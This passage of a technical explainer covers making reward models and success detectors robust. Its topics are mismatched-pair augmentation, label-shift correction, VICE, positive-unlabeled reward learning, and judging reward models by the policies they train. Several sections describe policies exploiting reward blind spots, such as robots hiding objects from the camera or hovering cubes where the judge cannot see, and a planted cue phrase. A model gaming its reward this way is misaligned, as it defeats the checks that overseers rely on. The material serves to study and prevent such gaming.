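- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't. The one that belongs wins.
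- In six pairs, neither response belongs to the prompt. The label is a tie.

About 60% of the winners in the original data were longer than the losers, so a reward model could do fairly well by preferring longer responses. In the eight mismatched pairs, the prompt's winner and loser both beat the same kinds of outside responses. The winner's advantage in length and the loser's disadvantage cancel, so preferring the longer response is right only about half the time. The same argument applies to bold text, stock phrases and any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, including features nobody has identified.

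Most of these pairs were too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those whose label differed from the model's prediction by at least 0.2. Adding the 700,000 original comparisons brought the total to 2.4 million training examples.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose by 14 points on difficult chat questions and fell by 4 points on reasoning. Liu and colleagues also used DPO to train policies on comparisons labelled by each reward model. The policies' length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the correction, it rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, while the average response became 29% shorter. Much of the measured gain therefore came from no longer rewarding length. ODIN, a method that removes only the length cue, reached a length-corrected win rate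 of 48.3%.

Leaving out the ties hardly changed the results. The corrected win rate fell by 0.8 points, and the score on MT-bench rose slightly. The mismatched pairs seem to account for most of the improvement. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing responses with random ones from other prompts is effective.

The method assumes that a losing response is still better than a response to a different question. This is doubtful when the losing response contains dangerous instructions and the other response is a harmless recipe. But accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, so the benefits outweighed any harm from these pairs on that benchmark.

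### Rewriting one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds comparisons between an answer and a rewrite known to be better or worse. Its method, CROME, uses a language model to list the qualities that determine a good answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites a weak answer to improve one of these qualities, or a strong answer to worsen one, and tries to leave the rest unchanged. CROME also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss for the comparisons and the tie loss given earlier for the ties, with equal weight.

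Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench. A pairwise model reads both responses together, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each one separately.

| Base model and type | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
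| Gemma 2 9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

CROME's advantage over RRM came mainly from safety and reasoning questions. On difficult chat questions, it did worse than RRM in three of the six rows.

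CROME's effect on output was tested through best-of-n sampling, without training a policy. At n = 4, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%. At n = 32, the figures were 45% and 22%. The gap widened because ties became rarer. At every n, CROME won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, so the results don't show that its advantage grows with stronger optimization.

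Srivastava and colleagues found paraphrases less useful for teaching invariance than ties with unrelated questions, and explain that a language model can change the content of an answer while rewording it. The ties avoid rewriting, but if judges value courtesy and the language model leaves it off its list of qualities that matter, a tie between a polite and a rude answer teaches the reward model to ignore courtesy.

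*HARVE* (2026) is an alternative that needs no retraining. It takes a small set of response pairs, each with one good response and one that exploits a known weakness, finds the internal directions that separate the two kinds, and removes those directions from the reward model's final layer. This method outperformed fine-tuning baselines in tests on eight reward models.

### Testing an augmentation before adopting it

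A small number of target labels is enough to reject a harmful augmentation, though it may not be enough to confirm a small benefit.

1. Write down the claim in one sentence, such as "moving the camera by up to 5 cm never changes whether the drawer is closed".
2. Show a judge 60 altered source examples without their labels. If the judge's answer never changes because of the alteration, the true rate of spoiled labels is probably below 5%.
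3. Train two reward models on the same labels for the same number of steps, one with the augmentation and one without. Repeat with a few random seeds if possible.
4. Run both on a random sample of unlabelled target pairs, and collect labels only for the pairs that they rank differently.
5. Alter some held-out examples in a way that should not matter and others in a way that should, and check how the scores respond.

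Step 4 saves labels because, as with the labelled probe, only disagreements affect the comparison. Suppose the two models disagree on 40 of 200 pairs, and the augmented model is right on 27 of the 40. It is right on 14 more pairs than the other model, so its accuracy is 7 points higher (14/200). If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. With 20 disagreements split 14 to 6, the figure would be about 12%. The 40 labels measure only the difference in accuracy, so a random probe is still needed to find out whether either model is accurate enough to use.

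Liu and colleagues' experiment with a planted cue is a good template for the first half of step 5. Before training, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses. They then added it at random to new responses and measured how often best-of-n sampling chose a response that contained it. This happened less often with the RRM than with the ordinary reward model. For the second half, engineers could remove the peg from an image or reverse the conclusion of an answer. A reward model has learned too much invariance if its score stays the same both when the phrase is added and when the peg is removed.

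## Success detectors when the policy's success rate changes

Suppose a success detector accepts 90% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones. Its precision, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes, depends on how often the policy succeeds. When half of a robot's attempts succeed, precision is 95%. When one in twenty succeeds, precision is only 49%, because in 1,000 attempts the detector accepts 45 of the 50 successes and about 48 of the 950 failures. A policy usually starts with a low success rate and, if training works, ends with a high one, so precision changes throughout training even when the detector, the camera and the task stay the same.

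### How false acceptances affect training

A policy can still learn from a detector with low precision. Suppose engineers retrain the policy after each round to reproduce the attempts that the detector accepted, in the same proportions. If the detector accepts every kind of failure equally often, each round multiplies the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) by 0.90/0.05, or 18. A policy that starts at 5% reaches 49% after one round and 94% after two.

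The result is very different if the errors are all on one kind of failure. Suppose the detector always accepts one behaviour, which makes up 5% of the failures, and rejects every other failure. Its precision at the start is the same, and the policy again reaches 49% after one round, but all of the policy's failures are now that behaviour. Each further round multiplies the odds of success by 0.9, so the success rate falls to 46%, then 43%.

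Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, tested this difference with a simulated robot arm that places cubes. They retrained the policy on attempts that a fixed vision-language model accepted. As a control, they shuffled the model's verdicts among the successes and among the failures, which kept the number of errors but broke their link to particular behaviours. In one setting, the robot often left the cube on the table behind the tray, where the mistake was hard to see from a low front camera. With the model's real errors, this failure made up 15.4% of final attempts and the success rate was 75.8%. With the shuffled errors, the figures were 1.2% and 92.8%. The real errors clearly left more of the targeted failures in four of the eight settings, and the difference was small or uncertain in the other four. Each setting had only five runs.

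### Correcting the odds

For any image x, the odds that it shows a success are

[frequency of x among successes / frequency of x among failures] × [success rate / failure rate].

Under label shift, successes and failures look as they did before, so only the second factor changes. The corrected odds are therefore

new odds = old odds × (new success rate / new failure rate) / (old success rate / old failure rate).

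If half of the detector's training examples were successes, the old class odds were 1. If the policy's success rate is now 10%, the new class odds are 1/9. An image that the detector scored at 0.9 had odds of 9, so its corrected odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, a probability of 0.5.

The correction adds the log of the ratio of class odds, here −2.20, to the raw score f. A detector that requires a probability of 0.85 accepts raw scores above 1.73 without the correction and above 3.93 with it. A raw score of 3.93 is an uncorrected probability of 0.98. If the success rate rises to 90%, the correction is +2.20 and the raw-score threshold falls to −0.46, an uncorrected probability of 0.39.

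The correction needs only a single number, whereas correcting for covariate shift requires a density ratio for every input. It also lets the predicted success rate change with the policy, while perfectly aligned features would keep that rate fixed. However, it never changes which of two attempts scores higher. When the success rate is low, it raises precision by rejecting more of the failures, but it also rejects some real successes.

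If the policy's reward is the raw score of the final image, the correction adds the same constant to every attempt's reward and so does not affect training. It matters when the reward depends on a threshold or a probability, or when an operator relies on the detector's verdicts. The correction assumes that the detector's probabilities were calibrated at the old success rate.

### Estimating the success rate without labels

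Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the share of successes that the detector accepts, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of failures that it accepts. If q is the share of all new attempts that it accepts, then

q = TPR × success rate + FPR × (1 − success rate),

and solving for the success rate gives

success rate = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the detector in the example accepts 13.5% of new attempts, the estimated success rate is (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85, or 10%. The acceptance rate overstates success when the true rate is below one third and understates it above that. For example, if 90% of attempts succeed, the detector accepts 81.5%.

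If TPR and FPR were known exactly, the 10% estimate from 1,000 unlabelled attempts would have a standard error of 1.3 points. But engineers have to measure these rates on labelled attempts that the detector did not train on, and with 200 successes and 200 failures the standard error rises to 2.1 points. Nearly all of the increase comes from uncertainty about FPR, because most of the unlabelled attempts are failures. At low success rates, labelling more failures therefore helps more than labelling more successes.

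Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the calculation to any number of outcomes, such as success, near miss and dropped object. They trace the idea back to epidemiology in the 1960s, where researchers had the same problem with imperfect screening tests. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the labelled data, and train the detector on one half.
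2. On the other half, record how often each combination of prediction and true label occurs. This table is the confusion matrix.
3. Record how often the detector makes each prediction on unlabelled target inputs.
4. Find the weight for each label that makes the weighted confusion matrix reproduce those frequencies.

For the example detector, with half of the labelled attempts successful, the equations are

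0.45 × w(success) + 0.025 × w(failure) = 0.135
0.05 × w(success) + 0.475 × w(failure) = 0.865.

The solution is a weight of 0.2 for successes and 1.8 for failures, which again corresponds to a success rate of 10%. Lipton and colleagues set any negative weight to zero and retrain the classifier with the weights. These weights are mild, with an effective sample size of 61% of the labelled data, compared with 13% for the robot states in the earlier section on weighted losses. Weights can lose their effect in a large network, so correcting the detector's odds directly is often the simpler choice.

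The detector doesn't need to be unbiased or well calibrated, because the confusion matrix measures its errors. If its score rarely crosses the threshold, engineers can average its predicted probabilities instead of using its verdicts. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the matrix built this way the soft confusion matrix.

Saerens and colleagues (2002) instead estimate the new success rate by expectation-maximization. The method starts with a guess for the rate, corrects every attempt's probability of success for that guess, takes the average corrected probability as the next guess, and repeats. Suppose the example detector outputs only two calibrated probabilities, 0.947 for accepted attempts and 0.095 for rejected ones. Starting from 50%, the successive estimates are 21%, 13.5%, 11.4% and 10.6%, converging to 10%.

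If the detector gives finer scores than yes or no, expectation-maximization can use the extra information, since a score far above the threshold counts for more than a borderline one. But it treats the scores as true probabilities, so miscalibration distorts the estimate. If the same detector outputs 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the estimate converges to 12.8%. The confusion-matrix method would still give 10%, so it is safer unless someone has checked the detector's calibration.

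### When the detector barely separates the classes

The formula for the success rate divides by TPR − FPR, so a small gap between them amplifies every error. The table assumes that the true success rate is 10% and that TPR and FPR are known.

| TPR | FPR | Change in the estimate when q is off by 1 point | Standard error with 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
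| 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.2 points | 1.3 points | about 400 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 2 points | 3.0 points | about 2,300 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 10 points | 15.8 points | about 62,000 |

The weakest detector can easily produce an impossible estimate. If it accepts 49% of attempts instead of the expected 51%, the formula gives a success rate of −10%.

Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their bound on the squared error of the weights grows with the inverse square of the confusion matrix's smallest singular value, which is zero when the detector cannot distinguish some classes. If this value falls below a chosen limit, their algorithm sets every weight to 1 and makes no correction. They also suggest choosing among detectors by this value, which can be estimated from labelled source data alone. The threshold for estimating the success rate can differ from the one that sets the reward, since a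 strict threshold might suit the reward but have a narrower gap between TPR and FPR than the estimate calls for.

### How often to re-estimate

The correction to the raw score depends on the odds of success, so a 5-point rise in the success rate changes it more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A rise from 5% to 10% changes the correction by 0.75, but a rise from 50% to 55% changes it by only 0.20. The correction therefore needs updating most often when the policy rarely fails or rarely succeeds.

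Each update uses a window of recent attempts. A long window reduces sampling error but includes attempts from older, usually worse, versions of the policy. Suppose the success rate is about 30% and rises by 1 point every 100 attempts. With the example detector, the latest 1,000 attempts give a standard error of 1.7 points, but their average lags 5 points behind the current policy. With the latest 200, the standard error is 3.8 points and the lag is 1 point. The total error is smallest with a window of about 400 attempts, and the best window would be shorter if the policy improved twice as fast.

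If the success rate changes only occasionally, Lipton and colleagues recommend correcting the detector only after a test has found a shift, because an unnecessary correction can add error. Evans and G'Sell provide a running test for this. For each attempt, let d be the detector's probability of success, calibrated at the old rate. The attempt contributes the factor

d × (new rate / old rate) + (1 − d) × (1 − new rate) / (1 − old rate).

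When testing for a change in success rate from 10% to 20%, an attempt with d = 0.9 contributes a factor of 1.89 and one with d = 0.05 contributes 0.94. One version of the test multiplies these factors, restarts from 1 whenever the product falls below 1, and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The new rate is usually unknown, so Evans and G'Sell average the product over a range of possible rates and consider only a window of recent attempts.

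### Progress scores instead of verdicts

Some reward models predict how much of a task the robot has completed instead of whether it succeeded. Label shift then becomes a change in the distribution of a continuous quantity, which statisticians call target shift. The weight is a function w(y) of the progress y, and it satisfies

density ratio of image x = average of w(y) over the progress values that x could show in the source data.

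Recovering w from these averages is hard because each one combines values of w at different points. If images of a drawer 60% closed look much like images of one 70% closed, very different values of w at those two points can produce nearly the same averages. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, estimate w from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, with a penalty that favours smooth functions. They prove that the error can shrink at the best possible rate for this problem, which depends on how smooth w is. At one moderate level of smoothness, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With a fixed number of classes, it takes about four times as much.

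The paper also shows that a regression trained with the estimated weights w can learn at the standard rate if the sample used to estimate w is large enough. With a smaller sample, the error in w dominates. The theory covers kernel methods, so the rates don't carry over directly to neural reward models. A practical compromise is to divide progress into a few levels and use the confusion-matrix method, as long as the appearance of images within each level doesn't change.

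### Detectors that train against the policy

Some methods update the detector throughout training, using the policy's own states as examples of failure. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced one called VICE. A user supplies examples of successful outcomes, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and collect the states that it visits.
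2. Train a classifier to distinguish the success examples from those states.
3. Update the policy using the success probability learned inside the classifier.

If the policy finds a state that fools the classifier, the next update marks that state as a failure. A classifier trained only once, on success examples and states from random behaviour, never receives this correction. The table gives each policy's final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, when the aim was to be at the goal at every step.

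| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking with four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

On two tasks, training with VICE got the robot closer to the goal than training on the true signal did, probably because the true signal gives no reward until the robot reaches the goal area. The learned reward can guide the robot towards that area.

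Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, adapted VICE to real robots. Their version draws failure examples from all the robot's past experience and periodically asks a person to label the highest-scoring state. They chose that state because a policy exploits false acceptances, which occur only among states the classifier scores highly. Each task used 80 success images and 25 to 75 queries. The full method succeeded in all ten trials on each of three tasks: pushing a mug, draping a cloth and shelving a book. On the same tasks, in that order, VICE without queries succeeded in 0, 10 and 6 trials, queries without VICE in 6, 10 and 0, and a fixed classifier in none.

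The weakness of treating every policy state as a failure grows as the policy improves, because more of those states are successes. Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy states, and the policy's successes look just like the examples. For an unmistakable success, the best possible classifier outputs

1 / (1 + success rate).

The classifier's score for a perfect outcome is 1 if the policy never succeeds, 0.67 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.5 if it always succeeds. With an acceptance threshold of 0.85, the classifier would reject perfect outcomes once the success rate passed 18%, and with a threshold of 0.6, once it passed 67%.

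VICE partly avoids this problem by including the policy's action probabilities in the classifier's formula. In theory, the classifier's output can fall to 0.5 while the success probability inside it stays high for real successes. But a flexible network can still lower its loss by using irrelevant differences, such as lighting, between the examples and the policy's successes.

### Treating the policy's attempts as unlabelled

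Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share s of them are successes, the classifier's average loss from labelling them all as failures is

U = s × (loss on the successes) + (1 − s) × (loss on the failures).

The loss on the policy's successes is unknown, but it equals the corresponding loss on the success examples, B, if the two look alike. Subtracting s × B from U therefore leaves the part of the loss that comes from real failures. With A as the loss from labelling the success examples correctly, the training loss is

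s × A + max(0, U − s × B).

The maximum prevents a form of overfitting. If U is 1.0, s is 0.5 and B is 2.4, the difference U − sB is −0.2, which is impossible for an average of positive losses. A negative difference usually means that the network has memorized the success examples and scores the policy's own successes much lower. Xu and Denil allow the difference to fall slightly below zero, to a fixed limit, because small training batches are noisy.

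The experiments covered simulated walking, lifting and stacking, with rewards computed from images and five runs per condition. The main baseline was an imitation method that treats all of the policy's behaviour as negative. On lifting, the baseline's classifier kept accepting its training demonstrations but accepted fewer and fewer new demonstrations of the same skill. The corrected classifier continued to accept both, and its policy came close to expert performance. On stacking, the corrected method fell short of the expert but did much better than the baseline.

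Xu and Denil also trained a classifier to identify states where an existing reward model is reliable, and set the reward to zero elsewhere. Without the classifier, a lifting robot kept receiving reward after it dropped the object, because its gripper was out of view, and a stacking robot hid the objects from the camera. The classifier suppressed the reward in both cases.

The share s should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. When s was too low, the classifier rejected everything, and when it was too high, the classifier accepted everything. On the lifting task 0.5 worked best, though they note that the best value depends on the task and the data. They suggest a running estimate of s as future work. The success-rate formula could provide that estimate if engineers have labelled failures to test the classifier on. If the stored states come from several versions of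 the policy, s should be the success rate across all of them, even if the current policy does much better.

### When the remaining failures look different

All these corrections assume that successes and failures each look the same as the success rate changes. This is doubtful for failures, because a policy may stop making obvious mistakes long before it stops making subtle ones. Liang and colleagues note that a success detector can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover.

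Engineers can first check whether the acceptance rate lies between the FPR and TPR. If the example detector accepts 93% of a large number of new attempts, a change in the success rate alone can't explain it. Lipton and colleagues suggest a more general test that needs no new labels. Engineers weight the labelled successes and failures to match the estimated success rate, then compare the average features of the weighted data with those of the new attempts. If the difference is larger than sampling error, something besides the success rate has changed. This test can miss changes that the chosen features don't capture.

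The main experiment of Guan and colleagues shows how much failures can change. A robot arm had to release a cube inside a tray while a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model judged the result from a low front camera. The judge's verdicts did not affect training. In each round, the robot made 100 attempts, and Guan and colleagues refitted the distribution of its movements to the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successful. They compared this policy with an untrained one and with a control refitted to all attempts. The table gives averages over 20 runs of five rounds each. A hover is a failure in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor.

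| Measure | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover and passed the judge | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers that passed the judge | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

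The trained policy produced far fewer undetected hovers per attempt, but the judge missed a larger share of its hovers, an increase of 18.9 points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1). When the cube hangs below the rim, the tray can hide the gap beneath it. The judge accepted 86% of the untrained policy's hovers below the rim and 6% of those above it, compared with 90% and 5% for the trained policy. Applying the untrained policy's acceptance rates to the trained policy's mix of heights gives an overall rate of about 48%, close to the observed figure, so nearly all of the increase comes from a larger share of hovers occurring below the rim.

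An ordinary test set had missed this weakness. The judge accepted none of the failures in that set, but all of the set's hovers in this setting were above the rim. In a later test with 40 scenes, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of the 160 above it.

Part of the effect may be specific to this robot. Refitting to all attempts raised the share of accepted hovers by 10.3 percentage points, even without selecting successes. The controller used the same height settings whether or not it released the cube, so learning to release from lower down probably also lowered the hovers. The evidence comes from a simulation with one judge, one task and one camera view, and each run of the trained policy left only 4 to 15 hovers. A neural policy might behave differently.

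If the effect occurs, the odds correction makes it worse. The odds of success rose from about 2 to 32, so a correction for label shift would add about 2.8 to every raw score. A judge calibrated on the untrained policy, with a threshold of 0.5, would then accept anything it had previously scored above 0.06. This would be correct if the failures still looked the same, but here it would let through even more of the hovers that are hard to see.

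The estimated success rate is much less sensitive to changes in the detector's false positive rate (FPR) once the policy is good. Suppose the example detector's FPR doubles from 5% to 10% without anyone noticing. At a true success rate of 5%, the estimate is 10.6%. At a true rate of 97%, the estimate is 97.2%, even though twice as many failures now pass. An accurate estimate late in training therefore doesn't show that the detector still catches failures.

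Stricter thresholds do not reliably help. In another of Guan and colleagues' settings, where the judge selected the training data, a threshold of 0.995 kept only about a third of real successes in the diagnostic set and lowered the final success rate from 91.4% to 72.8%. Checking each accepted attempt from a second camera angle raised the rate to 93.8% but required another query to the judge.

Measuring the detector on current failures takes many labels when failures are rare. At a success rate of 97%, 100 random attempts contain about three failures. Estimating the share of failures that the detector accepts with a standard error of 10 percentage points could take about 25 failures, which means labelling more than 800 attempts. Engineers can reduce the number of labels by staging failures close to the boundary of success, such as a cube held just above the tray floor, and measuring how often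 the detector accepts them. They still need some random attempts, because staged failures cover only the mistakes someone has thought of.

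## Judging an adapted reward model by the policy it produces

An adapted reward model can rank more held-out comparisons correctly than the original and still produce a worse policy. Held-out accuracy counts every comparison equally, while a policy in training moves towards whatever the reward model scores highest. To find out whether an adaptation worked, engineers have to optimize one policy against the original reward model and another against the adapted one, then compare the two policies.

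### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose five responses to a prompt have true values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Reward model A ranks them 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, from best to worst. It is wrong on the four pairs that include the worst response and right on the other six, so its accuracy is 60%. Reward model B ranks them 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. It is right only on the four pairs that include the best response, so its accuracy is 40%. If a policy learns to give the top-ranked response, it will give the worst response when trained on model A and the best when trained on model B.

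How much this matters depends on how strong the optimization is. The table gives the average true value of the top-scoring response among n responses drawn at random from the five.

| n | Model A (60% accurate) | Model B (40% accurate) | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

At n = 2 the models tie, because A's four errors lose as many points in total as B's six. Ranking a response worth 1 above one worth 5 loses 4 points, while five of B's six errors lose only 1 or 2. As n grows, only the top of the ranking counts. Model A's single flaw is one badly overrated response, which stronger optimization selects more often.

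### Regret

Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and what it could have achieved. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it for language models as

regret = (best − achieved) / (best − worst),

where best and worst are the highest and lowest true rewards that any policy could reach within a given KL divergence from the starting policy. Nobody can find the best policy for a real language model, so they train a second policy directly on the gold reward, with the same hyperparameters, and compute

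(gain from training on the learned reward) / (gain from training on the gold reward),

with both gains measured in gold reward. If the gold-trained policy improves from 1.0 to 3.0 and the other from 1.0 to 2.2, the ratio is 0.6. A negative ratio means that training made the policy worse.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that, for a given data distribution, a low enough training error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model has an error that low and still produces a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when policy training penalizes distance from the starting policy.

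For example, ordinary responses might have a true reward of 0, which the reward model scores correctly, while one response in a hundred is harmful, with a true reward of −1, but is scored at +1. The average error on the labelled data is then 0.02. By the exponential formula given earlier, a policy trained with a KL coefficient of 0.5 produces harmful responses 7% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.1, it produces them 99.6% of the time, and the reward model's average error on its responses is 1.99.

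The reward model's average error on the policy's outputs is at most its average error on the labelled data times the largest density ratio. If the density ratios reach 100, the reward model would need an error below 0.001 on the labelled data to guarantee an error below 0.1 on the policy's outputs. Held-out accuracy on a few thousand comparisons cannot establish an error that low.

### Benchmark scores and policy quality

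These results describe what can happen but not how often it does, so several groups have optimized policies against many reward models and correlated the policies' performance with the reward models' accuracy.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold model for the other nine. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a new benchmark, where the usual task is to pick the one correct response out of four. They also used each model to choose among 16 responses on seven tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and trained policies with PPO on 17 models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models each label the same 128,000 responses for DPO training. Users of Chatbot Arena,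 a public site for blind comparisons of chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

Razin and colleagues compared their five learned reward models with an altered copy of the true reward that ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses similar scores. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested 17 reward models on M-RewardBench, an existing multilingual benchmark, and on its own benchmark, CARE. *R-Align* (2026) studied language models that write a rationale before giving a verdict.

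| Study | Optimization | Correlation between accuracy and policy quality |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 0.61 (rank correlation), 0.64 (linear) |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 0.77 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | GRPO | Below 0.32 on M-RewardBench, above 0.77 on CARE |
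| *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| Razin and colleagues | RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO | −0.28 on the policy's own responses, −0.51 on others |

A reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of best-of-n selection well, but that of reinforcement learning much less reliably. Wen and colleagues say this is because best-of-n is a more local and stable kind of optimization.

The studies disagree partly because they compared different ranges of reward models. In the study by Malik and colleagues, the weakest reward models produced worse PPO policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. The reward models in *R-Align* all had accuracies between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with policy quality. Most adaptations change accuracy by a few points, so they may well fall in a range where accuracy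 no longer predicts policy quality.

Within that range, other properties matter more. Malik and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap between base models. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models depended on the starting policy. An adapted reward model that works for one policy therefore needs a new test before it is used for another.

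The negative correlations that Razin and colleagues found between accuracy and improvement depend on their altered copy of the true reward, which was perfectly accurate but improved the policy slowly. They note that the correlation is not always negative. An average of accuracy and score variance correlated at 0.94 with the gain in true reward, better than either did alone, but six reward models are too few to settle on a formula.

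Frick and colleagues' result is the most encouraging for accuracy because it comes from human votes. But they tested only nine reward models, so the 95% interval for their correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and they tried many combinations of metric and subject before reporting the best. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Policies trained with four of the nine reward models scored slightly below the untrained model. The best policy scored 38 points above it on the Arena scale, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons against it.

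They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of about 0.80. This fits the five-response example, since a policy can exploit any weak area. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that benchmark scores and policy quality also diverge because benchmarks cover too few kinds of task and because accuracy doesn't measure whether the size of a score difference means anything.

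Several of the higher figures come from researchers evaluating their own benchmark. The paper that introduces CARE reports that it predicts policy quality better than M-RewardBench, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for its own benchmark. *R-Align* reports a correlation of 0.95 for its own measure, which also checks the rationale. Independent replications would make these claims more convincing.

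Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small language models to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different stages of training, with accuracies between 44% and 77%. For each of relevance, factuality and completeness, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of that range.

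The evidence for this paradox is weak. The judges were other reward models with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, only about one percentage point higher than the best models under test (69%, 77% and 70%). With many noisy runs, the best policy will usually not come from the most accurate reward model, even if accuracy helps on average. Reward models saved at different stages also differ in the size and spread of their scores, which affect policy training separately from accuracy.

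### When accuracy would be enough

There is one case in which accuracy fully determines how much of the learned reward is real. Wen and colleagues consider a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If a policy then gains one point of proxy reward by selecting high scores, the expected gain in true reward is

sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)).

(This is a closed form of a relation they solve numerically.) An accuracy of 65% gives 0.21, 75% gives 0.5, and 84% gives 0.77. The measured reward models did not all follow this curve. With one model as gold, the gold score hardly fell as optimization increased, as expected if the errors were pure noise. With another, it declined for nearly every proxy, including some of similar accuracy. Noise cannot explain that decline, so some of the errors must depend on the content of the response.

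Wen and colleagues also tested whether accuracy predicts policy performance better when the test responses come from the model under optimization. For PPO, the rank correlation rose from 0.61 with the benchmark's original responses to 0.65, but for best-of-n it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. This seems to conflict with the finding of Razin and colleagues that reward models with low accuracy on the policy's own responses train policies poorly. The results probably differ because Wen and colleagues' reward models varied only in label noise, which affects all responses alike, while those of Razin and colleagues had learned from different mixtures of responses, as adapted and unadapted reward models do.

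The choice of pairs mattered more. For PPO, the reward model's accuracy best predicted policy quality when measured on pairs of one very good and one middling response, while pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better for best-of-n. Engineers who plan long policy training should therefore include some strong responses in their labelled probe.

### Choosing settings without target labels

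Every adaptation method has settings to choose, such as the exponent that flattens the weights, the coefficient of the alignment loss or the width of the randomization. The main weakness of importance-weighted cross-validation, described earlier, is its variance.

In the earlier robot example, the weights are about 0.14 for states far from the goal, 1.2 for those near it and 12 for those at its edge. Suppose a success detector is wrong on 10% of the far states, 20% of the near ones and 40% of the edge ones. Its error rate is then 14% on the labelled distribution and 31% on the states that the policy visits. The weighted estimate of that 31% has a standard error of 5.3 points with 1,000 held-out labels. With 100 labels, the standard error is 17 points, which is too large for choosing between settings.

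Deep embedded validation, which You, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces this variance. It computes the weights from the network's internal features instead of the raw inputs, then uses the fact that correct weights average 1. If the held-out sample happens to contain too many edge states, the average weight rises above 1, and the estimated loss is probably too high as well. The method therefore computes

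estimate = average of (w × loss) − c × (average of w − 1),

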